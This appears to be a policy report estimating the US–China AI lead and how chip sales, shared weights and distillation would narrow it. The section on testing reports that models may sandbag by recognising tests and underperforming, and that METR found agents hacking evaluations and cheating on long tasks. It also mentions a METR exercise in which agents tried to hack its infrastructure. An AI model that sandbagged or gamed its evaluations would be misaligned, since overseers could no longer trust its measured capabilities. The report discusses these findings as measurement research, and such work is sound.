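K3 was about five months behind, which looks slightly better than average for an open model. Epoch's average lag for open models is four months, or six under its strict comparison, and scaling01's method is closer to the strict one. K3 looks much better in points, at about 4.5 behind Fable 5 compared with an average gap of 8.

The forward-looking estimates project when Chinese developers will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scaling01 put at 161 on Epoch's scale by converting Anthropic's figures. Moonshot's trend reaches that score on 23 December 2026, Z.ai's on 31 December and China's overall trend in March 2027. A government deciding in July whether to share a model of that class would therefore have stood to give up a lead of about nine months, even though headlines suggested that China had caught up.

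### How hard the testers try

A model's score depends partly on the test conditions. Testers choose the instructions, the tools, how long the model may work, how many attempts it gets and whether its safeguards are on. Better choices reveal more of what the model can do, and testers often test the two sides' models under different conditions without meaning to.

The number of attempts each model gets can widen the measured lead or even reverse it. Suppose the leader's model solves a hacking task 20 per cent of the time and the follower's solves it 10 per cent of the time. With ten independent attempts each, the chances of at least one success are 89 and 65 per cent, so a gap of 10 points becomes 24. If the tester gives the follower ten attempts and the leader one, the follower appears to lead by 65 per cent to 20. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands a task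 will often misunderstand it again, so the effect is smaller in practice.

Token budgets matter for the same reason (tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write). AISI's cyber ranges let a model use around 100 million tokens, and MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code, allows up to a billion per model, according to scaling01. GLM-5.2's lag is longer on the ranges than on AISI's short tasks. This fits the idea that cheap, short tests understate a trailing model's lag, although the ranges also differ from the short tasks in other ways. scaling01 thinks most benchmarks understate the gap partly because testers lack the money and time to draw out a model's best performance.

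*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an estimate by Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times the computing power available to ordinary users. If that is roughly right, a company can do things with a released model that no public test would reveal. American companies have more chips than Chinese ones, so public tests probably understate their capabilities by more.

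METR researchers recently found a sign that token use distorts comparisons over time. OpenAI had published figures on how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predicted text from its own codebase before any further training. METR calculated that the models' errors had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022 to 2025. Yet neither Epoch's index nor METR's own showed a similar acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the researchers suspect that models differ in how well they use extra tokens. Neither index limits how much a model can write, so a weaker predictor that reasons well at length can score as high as a stronger one that doesn't.

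The researchers offered this only as a possible explanation, in a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described the same split, saying that large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, produced big gains on Epoch's index but almost no change in prediction error.

Models from two countries can get the same score while using different amounts of computation. According to scaling01, K3 needs more reasoning than the American models to get its results, and the indexes do not adjust for this. These countries may therefore be able to run very different numbers of copies, particularly if one has fewer or older chips, a difference that would matter a great deal to a military planner.

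Safeguards make the leader look weaker in dangerous subjects. American developers train their public models to refuse help with hacking and biological weapons, and add filters to block it. A tester using the public version will count a refusal as a failure. If a model could solve 80 per cent of hacking tasks but refuses a quarter of them, it scores 60 per cent and looks no better than a rival that can solve only 60 per cent. If the rival's weights are public, the tester can retrain it until it stops refusing. Comparing an unrestricted Chinese model with a restricted American one will therefore understate the American lead. A government can correct this for domestic developers by asking them for a version without safeguards.

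Models can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests often look different from ordinary use, with tidy instructions and invented names, and a model that detects this may behave differently. It might underperform because it learned in training that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions, or because its developer wanted it to. The side whose models sandbag looks weaker than it is, and more testing of the same kind won't reveal the sandbagging.

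Testers need the developer's help to detect whether a model is deliberately underperforming. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used another AI to review the model's reasoning and had OpenAI answer a checklist about the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was probably not deliberately underperforming. American testers can run an open Chinese model themselves and read its reasoning, but they can't expect Moonshot or DeepSeek to answer a checklist.

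Models that cheat on tests get higher scores. The review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. A year later, METR again found that agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in runs on long tasks that first looked successful. Testers who don't read what the agent did will credit the model with abilities it lacks, and the measured lead will be wrong if one side's models cheat more than the other's.

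### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public estimates measure the lag from one release to another, but a company has a model before it releases it. The best-documented case is Mythos Preview. According to its system card, Anthropic's report on the model and its tests, staff could use it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it on 7 April as part of a project called Glasswing. scaling01 cautions that the February version may not have been identical to the one announced. Fable 5, which scored about the same as Mythos Preview, followed on 9 June.

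The estimated lead depends as much on the starting date as on the test. Z.ai's trend reaches Mythos Preview's level at the end of December, which is 10.2 months after staff got access, 8.8 months after the announcement and 6.7 months after the release of Fable 5.

The delay between a model's publication and its release varies widely. Epoch AI dates the publication of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, almost four months later. Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no score. In July 2026 scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger models because the law on releasing models with dangerous cyber and biological abilities was uncertain. If so, K3 had caught up only with the models that the American companies were willing to release.

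The hidden part of the lead is sometimes small. In November METR published a chart of Anthropic's progress that included several internal models. dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of them had the same dates as public models and differed from them by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay took each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. When a company releases a model after a few weeks of internal testing, little of its lead is hidden.

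METR has seen more of these models than any other outside group that has published its findings. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used them. It ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when progress was easy to check, as in rebuilding software or finding vulnerabilities, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

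Kinniment and colleagues found a similar pattern in public models that November, with the best results on tasks that are easy to check. The internal models of early 2026 therefore seem to have had the same strengths to a greater degree, rather than entirely different ones. The report was about the risk of AI agents acting without permission, and METR did not use it to compare countries. No Chinese company took part, so METR's access gives no evidence about what Chinese laboratories are holding back.

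METR studied Anthropic in more depth in the autumn, using company data on training, computing power and internal benchmark scores, as well as interviews with staff. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the speedup. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a milder interpretation, in which Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The internal models make that interpretation hard to maintain. dprkay, looking at the same chart, thought that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fitted quite well.

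Faster progress by the leader can shorten the lag, measured as the time since the leader was at the follower's level, without bringing the follower any closer to catching up. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead and has been gaining 15 points a year. It was at the follower's level 6.4 months ago. If it had been gaining 30 points a year, it would have been at that level only 3.2 months ago. In both cases, a follower gaining 15 points a year needs 6.4 months to reach the leader's current level.

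Even full access leaves a lot of doubt. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

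The public can't check either judgement in full. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern makes sense, but the same evidence would help a government estimate the lead.

### What a government sees at home and abroad

Governments know more about their own laboratories than about a rival's, though less than one might expect. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the American think tank IAPS, says outsiders have a limited view of how companies use their best internal models. METR gained access because four companies agreed to give it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted report, which suggests that legislators had not seen it. But Congress can subpoena an American company, and the White House can ask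 it for a briefing. Neither can compel DeepSeek or Moonshot to hand over a report or give a briefing. Whatever American intelligence agencies know about unreleased Chinese models is secret.

This difference biases the two governments in opposite directions. Suppose the true lag between the laboratories is six months. American companies hold a model for a month and a half before releasing it, and Chinese companies hold theirs for two weeks. The public record then shows a lag of five months:

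public lag = true lag + Chinese delay − American delay = 6 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 5

An American official who knows when the American company first had its model, but sees the Chinese model only on release, will calculate a lead of 6.5 months. A Chinese official who knows when the Chinese company first had its model, but sees the American one only on release, will calculate 4.5 months. The two-month difference is the sum of the two release delays, and neither official is wrong about the models themselves. If the American delay were as long as o3's, the difference would be more than four months.

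Published weights reduce uncertainty about released models, but mostly for the US government. American testers can examine K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro as thoroughly as they like, while Chinese testers can reach the best American models only through an interface, if at all. American testers have the same difficulty with Chinese models whose developers keep the weights private, such as Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

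## How much a transfer narrows a lead

The amount a transfer narrows a lead is the lead without the transfer minus the lead with it, at the same date. If a rival is eight months behind when it buys chips and six months behind a year later, the sale may have narrowed the lead by two months or not at all, because the rival might have gained those two months anyway. Only one of the two leads actually happens, so every estimate of the narrowing depends on a guess about the other.

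### A rival that receives an older model

In a simple example, which isn't a forecast, a rival lags the leader by *L* months. Both improve at the same pace, so the lag stays at *L* without a transfer. If the rival receives a model that matches the leader's frontier from *a* months ago, its lag immediately drops from *L* to *a*, which narrows the lead by *L* − *a* months. If *a* exceeds *L*, the lead doesn't change because the rival already has a better model.

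From then on the received model ages. After t months it matches the frontier of a + t months ago, while the rival's own work keeps it L months behind as before. The rival uses whichever model is better, so

narrowing after t months = L − a − t, until it reaches zero

If a rival is eight months behind and receives a model that is two months old, the lead initially shrinks by six months. Three months later, the lead is only three months narrower than it would have been without the transfer. After six months, the rival's own models are as good as the one it received, so the transfer no longer narrows the lead. The narrowing averages three months over the first half of the year and zero over the second, or 1.5 months over the whole year.

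Transferring an older model narrows the lead by less and for a shorter time. If the rival is eight months behind, a brand-new frontier model narrows the lead by an average of 2.7 months over the first year, and a five-month-old model by only 0.4 months.

If the leader improves faster than the rival, the effect of transferring a frontier model lasts as long as the forward-looking lag, which scaling01 estimated at nine to eleven months in July 2026.

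### Effects that last longer, or never arrive

If the transferred model writes code and runs experiments, it may also speed up the rival's own research. Suppose that research goes 20 per cent faster for as long as the transferred model is better than the rival's own. The rival then needs five months instead of six to match the transferred model, and stays seven months behind afterwards instead of eight.

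The effect lasts even longer if the rival can build on the weights. A rival that kept improving the received model as fast as the leader improved its own would stay two months behind indefinitely. That would take most of the leader's chips and know-how, but building on someone else's weights is normal practice. According to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, the American company Cursor based its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

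Delay, by contrast, reduces how much a transfer narrows the lead. A rival that needs three months to install chips or learn to run a two-month-old model in effect receives a five-month-old one. The table compares these cases, all with L = 8 and a = 2.

| What the rival does with the model | Largest narrowing (months) | Narrowing after a year | Average over the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it at once | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |
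| Needs three months to get it running | 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Also does research 20 per cent faster while it helps | 6 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Improves it as fast as the leader improves its own | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

A transfer narrows a lead less when the recipient is short of chips, and test scores don't show the difference. A rival that can run only a few copies of a model gets the same score as one that can run a million, but gets far less research or military use out of the model.

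In *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) found that leaders are more likely to block a transfer when the follower's capacity to absorb it is limited, and also when the gap is large. In their model, each country divides its resources between weapons and consumer goods, and better technology helps it make both. If conflict breaks out, the two sides compete for all the consumer goods, and each gets a share equal to its share of the weapons.

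When conflict is certain, a leader with a capacity of 100 gets about 42 against a follower with 20, according to their formulas. If a transfer raised the follower to 100, the leader would get 50, because there would be more to divide. If the follower could absorb only enough to reach 30, the leader would get about 35, because a follower with 30 would still put everything into weapons. Against a follower that starts at 10, the leader gets about 54 without a transfer, so it would refuse even one that raised the follower to 100.

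Camacho and colleagues tested the theory against international patent flows from 1995 to 2018. Fewer patents went from leaders to followers where there was conflict, a larger gap or less capacity to absorb technology. This fits the theory, but companies also have little reason to file patents in countries where nobody could use the invention, so it is weak evidence that governments were blocking transfers.

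### Weights, access, methods and test results

Transferring weights comes closest to the simple account, because the rival gets the whole model at once. The relevant lag for the formula is the rival's lag in the ability that worries the government. GLM-5.2 was about three and a half months behind on a general index and almost seven months behind on long simulated cyberattacks. Five-month-old American weights would have advanced its ability to carry out long attacks by roughly two months, but would not have improved its general ability.

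For a rival short of chips, interface access has an advantage over weights, because the model runs on the leader's computers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, alleges that Chinese laboratories use American models as tools for their own AI research. When the leader closes the account, the direct benefit ends, and the rival keeps only what it has learned or collected.

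The effect of chips builds up as the buyer finishes training runs on them, and then lasts for as long as they remain useful.

How much sharing a safety method narrows a lead depends on how much the method speeds up the rival's research and how soon the rival would have found it alone. If a method makes the rival's research 2 per cent faster and the rival would have found it in ten months, the lead shrinks by a lasting 0.2 months, or about six days. A method as useful as training on human ratings would narrow the lead far more. No one has measured the speed-up from any particular safety method, so the calculation can only show what a government would have to believe for the loss to be large.

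Sharing test results can narrow a lead without transferring any technology, because the results can show that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, since once one laboratory succeeds, others put in the effort to repeat it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Both developers had already made their results public, though, so a confidential exchange of scores would add to this effect only where it covered abilities the rival had not yet seen, mainly those of internal models.

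### What distillation has added to Chinese models

Distillation is the best-documented and most disputed transfer between American and Chinese developers. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who trains open models, argued in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's total was too small to have a noticeable effect on its next model.

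Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The open model Olmo 3, which Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of this kind in one stage of its training. The amount the two companies collected is large enough to improve a model meaningfully, but Lambert didn't consider it a crucial factor and doubted that anyone could easily measure its effect as a difference in months.

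Epoch AI has made the most careful estimate of how much computing power distillation saves. One of its methods compares small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary models, and estimates how much more initial training an ordinary model would need to get the same score. The ordinary model would need several times more on graduate-level science questions, and hundreds of times more or beyond on a maths test. Because the saving varies so much between the two tests, it is weak evidence about general ability. Epoch AI tentatively guesses from broader evidence, such as how well OpenAI's "mini" models do for their size, that distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold overall. Chinese developers had about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, so this would make up for part of that gap.

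Distillation also works less well for smaller students. DeepSeek-R1, with 37 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses for each token), scored 71.5 per cent on the science questions. A student with 32 billion scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. A developer therefore still needs many chips to make a good copy.

#### From computing power to months

Converting a saving in computing power into months of lead takes another assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a rule of thumb that ten times the computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. If every equal multiple of computing power is worth the same amount of time, a threefold saving is worth 6 to 11 months. That looks too high, because it would mean that without distillation Chinese models would be at least twice as far behind as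 most tests show they are now.

Anthropic has made a similarly sized estimate. In May 2026 it put the American lead at "at least several months" and argued that shutting off both distillation and illicit access to chips might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If today's lead is eight months, the two channels together would account for 4 to 16 months, though part of the larger lead would come from the growth of American computing power. Anthropic gives no method for its 12-to-24-month range, and it has a commercial interest in rules that protect its models. The range is also exactly what the rule of thumb gives for a tenfold advantage, so the two are probably not independent evidence.

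#### The dispute over Kimi K3

The White House accused China of distillation on an "industrial scale" in April 2026. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that the company had built it partly from the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Beijing called the general accusations baseless, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for Kratsios's allegation.

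Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot. Xia wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record. But Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. Five weeks is still too short to develop a model from scratch, though perhaps long enough to add Fable's answers to the last stages of training a nearly finished one. Fable therefore can't have been the main source of K3's ability, but it may have contributed.

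Several researchers do not see distillation as the main explanation for K3's capabilities. Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect told MarketWatch that distillation is only a small part of the training process. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Lambert put the gap at three to five months, down from a debated six to nine, and credited Moonshot with scaling up known methods. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, thought a small, very talented team had made up for much of its lack of computing power.

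#### What a student can learn

Experiments on small models suggest that distillation still matters even when a developer can use reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on the same models, reinforcement learning beat distillation, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. The combined method was tested only on models with at most 3 billion parameters, so the size of the gain may not carry over to frontier models.

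*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, fits this result. The researcher argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from later reinforcement learning, which each developer has to do with its own chips. Chinese laboratories could hire experts at home to write equally good data, the researcher adds, and probably distil because it is much cheaper and less trouble. If so, without distillation they would do the same training more slowly and at greater cost, and distillation narrows the lead only by the time and money it saves them.

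The White House argued in a memorandum of 23 April that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this was no longer always true, and gave GLM 5.1's hacking ability as an example.

K3's results in the same subject suggest the opposite. AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. K3 averaged 32 per cent and never gained full control, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent and gained it in 20 cases. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters block answers about advanced hacking, so a student model trained on Claude's outputs would get no examples of them. That is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less on hacking,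 and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

American developers also distill Chinese models. Thinking Machines, for example, trained its Inkling model partly on outputs from Kimi K2.5. Help that both sides receive equally doesn't narrow the lead, so estimates of the narrowing that count only Chinese developers' gains will be too high by the amount American developers gain.

Training the same frontier model twice, once with the American outputs and once without, would measure the effect directly. Moonshot or MiniMax could do this, but nobody has published such a comparison. Anthropic's logs record how much the companies collected, not how much it helped them.

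### What chip sales do to the lead

Most estimates of the effects of chip sales cover only computing power. The best-known, from the American think tank Institute for Progress, estimate the chips that each country would acquire in 2026. The first covers the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's then-leading Blackwell chip. The second, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), covers the H200, the best chip of the previous generation.

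| Scenario for 2026 | American advantage in new computing power |
|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling (B30A study) | 31 times |
| B30A sales allowed | Less than 4 times |
| Most aggressive sales of B30As and similar chips | China ahead by 1.1 times |
| No exports, no smuggling (H200 study) | 21 to 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales | 1.3 to 4.0 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, with American companies using Blackwell's fastest arithmetic | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

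The Institute for Progress worked through nine scenarios for exporting the H200 to China. It assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much as they would have on Blackwells and get 70 per cent as much computing power, and that Beijing would contribute as much as $15 billion more in subsidies. It also assumed that the sales would add to China's supply without displacing Chinese chips, because Chinese factories can't meet demand. Its estimates span large ranges because demand is uncertain and because it is unclear whether American developers can use Blackwell's low-precision arithmetic, which H200s lack. Making H200s also uses memory and packaging capacity that could go to Blackwells, so the sales may slow the leader as well as help the follower.

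In January 2026 the US government allowed H200 sales to China case by case, capped at half the number sold to American customers. Estimates of how many chips the cap permits differ by more than a factor of two. They are about 890,000 in IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, up to one million from the Institute for Progress, and as many as two million in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. IAPS calculates that 890,000 chips would raise China's total processing power by over 250 per cent compared with its projected level for 2026.

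#### The chips a rival has anyway

Comparing chip sales with a scenario of no exports and no smuggling overstates how much the sales narrow the lead. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips (the H200's predecessor) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad. By Astral Codex Ten's account of the B30A study, smuggling at the usual rate would cut the American advantage from 31 times to 10 without any legal sales. Legal sales would then cut it from 10 to 4, which on a logarithmic scale is less than half the drop from 31 to 4.

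Chinese production changes the baseline much less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes very high output from Huawei and still finds that it would produce about 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

#### From chips to months

Nobody has measured how many months of lead a given number of chips is worth, so any estimate of how much a transfer narrows a lead depends heavily on the conversion used. The AI Frontiers article puts the current ratio of American to Chinese computing power at 9 to 12, and CAISI measured a lag of about eight months in May, so a tenfold advantage might be worth about eight months. Astral Codex Ten's rule gives 12 to 24 months. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China will be three to six months behind with a fifth of the computing power. That is closer to the eight-month figure,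 which would give a lag of 5.6 months for a fivefold advantage. The paper's reason is that the lead depends on how much computing power one project has, and China could concentrate its chips better.

If Chinese computing power rose to 3.5 times its baseline, as IAPS estimates for sales at the cap, a tenfold American advantage would fall to just under threefold. Once the buyers had trained models on the new chips, this would narrow the lead by about 4 months using the eight-month conversion, or 7 to 13 months using Astral Codex Ten's. By the same arithmetic, the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's middle estimate would narrow it by one to four months.

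Sales so far have been much smaller. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported allowances of up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of that generation of chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't explain why.

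At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of IAPS's figure for the cap. They would add a little over 20 per cent to China's processing power. That would narrow the lead by under a month on one conversion and one to two months on the other, and by less if many of the chips sit unpowered in Hong Kong. A government that had judged the policy by the estimates for unlimited sales would have expected the lead to narrow by several times as much.

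#### Evidence from the export controls

Export controls since 2022 have withheld what sales would transfer, so their effect should show how much sales would narrow the lead. Analysts disagree about that effect. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that without export controls, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have bought the most advanced manufacturing machines in 2019 and would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. Chinese models had still stayed close to American ones on benchmarks, however, and the article concludes that the controls had not seriously slowed them.

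RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the controls have slowed China substantially, and that they affect its whole industry more than any single training run. A country short of chips can still train one very good model, but it will struggle to run it for millions of users or to support many competing laboratories. The two accounts are compatible if the controls mostly limit the breadth of China's AI industry, which a lag between the best models doesn't measure. Fortune (2025) quoted Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS, who doubted that even very strict controls could keep the United States more than one or two years ahead. If he is right, chip sales could shorten the lead by at most one or two years, unless China overtook the United States.

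## Whether uncertainty makes governments overestimate the loss

An official who asks how many months of lead a sale of advanced chips would cost will find estimates from under one month to about a year. It would be easy to take the top of that range and refuse the sale. The argument that uncertainty makes governments overestimate the loss from sharing runs as follows:

- Nobody can measure the lead.
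- Officials who can't measure the lead plan for the worst case.
- In the worst case, a transfer closes the lead.
- A government that refuses a transfer never learns what the transfer would have done, so it never corrects its mistake.

Each of these claims is partly true. But the argument wrongly assumes that errors in measuring the lead all go in the same direction and that a cautious decision implies a wrong estimate.

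### How much officials know

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of it are often inaccurate. American beliefs about the US lead over China have changed greatly in a few years. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts put the lead at three years or more in late 2022, when the United States introduced its first controls on advanced chips. People spoke of months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and of weeks in July 2026, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the competition at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow that he didn't think anybody "truly knows what's going on".

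Still, officials can know roughly how large a lead is without knowing it exactly. Even with a generous allowance for error, Kimi K3 was between just under three months and just over seven months behind. Officials also got evidence quickly. Within a week of Moonshot announcing the model, the British and American institutes had published their first joint results on its hacking ability, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

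Some forecasts have also been accurate. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told senior American officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up five months later, according to The Washington Times (2025). Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI called this a "jarring moment" for the company and the government, because they had expected an American laboratory to catch up first. People were shocked even though the estimate of the lead was right, so shock in Washington is weak evidence that an estimate was wrong.

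Officials know much less about a rival's unreleased models and about how far the rival would get without help. They need to know both to estimate the loss from a transfer.

### Which way the errors run

Suppose a rival is four months behind on public tests, and the leader is considering sharing the weights of its best public model. An official who relies on those tests will expect sharing to cut the lead from four months to zero.

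If the leader also has internal models that are three months ahead of its public ones, the real lead is seven months, and sharing leaves three. The official is right that sharing would shorten the lead by four months, but wrong to think that this is the whole lead. That mistake could easily change the decision, because a government might agree to give up four months of a seven-month lead but refuse to give up a four-month lead entirely. American officials should be less likely than the public to make this mistake, since they can ask American companies what they haven't released.

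Now suppose the rival is the one holding back, and its unreleased models are two months ahead of its published ones. It is then only two months behind the model on offer, so it gains two months instead of four. In this case the official overestimates the loss and can't easily find out, because the evidence is on the rival's computers.

Tuning models to public tests has the opposite effect. If the rival's models do better on well-known benchmarks than on fresh problems, their true lag might be seven months instead of four. The transfer would then narrow the lead by seven months, and the official would have underestimated the loss by three months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did much worse on a private software test than on a public one, may be an example.

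The table extends the example to other sources of error. The last two have nothing to do with test scores.

| What the official misses | Estimated lead | Estimated narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's unreleased models | Too short | Right in months, too large as a share of the lead |
| The rival's unreleased models | Too long | Too large |
| The rival's tuning to public tests | Too short | Too small |
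| Saturation of the tests | Usually too short | Usually too small |
| Safeguards that hold back only the leader's model in tests | Too short | Too small, if the rival can strip them out |
| The rival's shortage of chips to run the model | Not affected | Too large |
| Capability the rival would have got by smuggling or distillation | Not affected | Too large |

Testing errors therefore mostly lead governments to underestimate the loss from a transfer, while mistakes about the rival's circumstances mostly lead them to overestimate it. For weights, the testing errors can be large. K3 was about a month and a half behind on one index and about five months behind on another, so an official who trusted the first would have underestimated the loss from sharing a frontier model by more than three months. For chips, the choice of baseline matters more, since estimates that assume no smuggling exaggerate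 the effect of legal sales. A government that accepted published figures without adjustment would probably underestimate the loss from sharing weights and overestimate the loss from selling chips.

### When uncertainty itself raises the expected loss

An official can also expect a larger loss because of uncertainty without having made any mistake. Suppose the rival's lag is equally likely to be three or nine months, and the leader is thinking of sharing a model that is six months old. If the lag is three months, the rival already has something better and the transfer changes nothing. If the lag is nine months, the lead narrows by three. The expected narrowing is

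½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5 months

The average lag is six months, and if the lag were exactly six months, sharing would not narrow the gap. An official who considered only the average would therefore expect no loss from sharing, even though the two possibilities together imply an expected loss.

Wider uncertainty makes the expected loss larger because the narrowing of the gap can't fall below zero. A longer lag than expected increases the leader's loss, but a shorter one doesn't produce an offsetting gain. If the lag is equally likely to be one month or eleven, the average is still six, but the expected narrowing rises to 2.5 months.

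How much uncertainty adds to the expected immediate loss depends on the age of the shared model. If the lag is equally likely to be three or nine months, sharing a three-month-old model narrows the gap by either zero or six months. The average is three months, the same as the narrowing calculated from the average lag of six months. Uncertainty adds nothing to the immediate loss when the model's age is no more than the shortest plausible lag, or when it is more than the longest. It adds most when the model's age is close to the best guess of the lag, and a cautious government might well choose such a model because it looks harmless.

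Over a longer period, uncertainty about a rival's lag raises the expected loss from sharing even a brand-new model, because a rival that is further behind both gains more and benefits for longer. If the lag is known to be six months, sharing a new model narrows the lead by an average of 1.5 months over the first year. If the lag is equally likely to be three or nine months, the expected average is about 1.9 months.

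Unbiased uncertainty about the partner's gain doesn't change the average utility in Grieco's formula, but uncertainty about the partner's lag does, because the gain isn't proportional to the lag. An official with an unbiased estimate of the lag can therefore be right to expect a larger loss than the one calculated from that estimate.

An official who is told that the lag is three or nine months, and who assumes nine, has a biased estimate. This official will expect to lose three months when the evidence supports 1.5. A second official might accept 1.5 and still refuse to share, because a 50% chance of losing three months is too much. Showing the first official the evidence should change the estimate. The second has made no factual error and would change the decision only if someone could show that the lag was probably three months.

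Outsiders can check for bias by recording estimates before the outcome is known. If the outcomes keep falling on the same side of the estimates, the estimates are biased. The few estimates mentioned here don't show a bias towards fear. The experts who spoke of a three-year lead in 2022 overestimated it, and OpenAI's estimate was about right.

### Planning for the worst case

American officials and their advisers speak in terms of worst cases. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he added that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House committee in April that selling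 advanced chips to China was like "selling rockets to the Soviets" during the moon race (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026).

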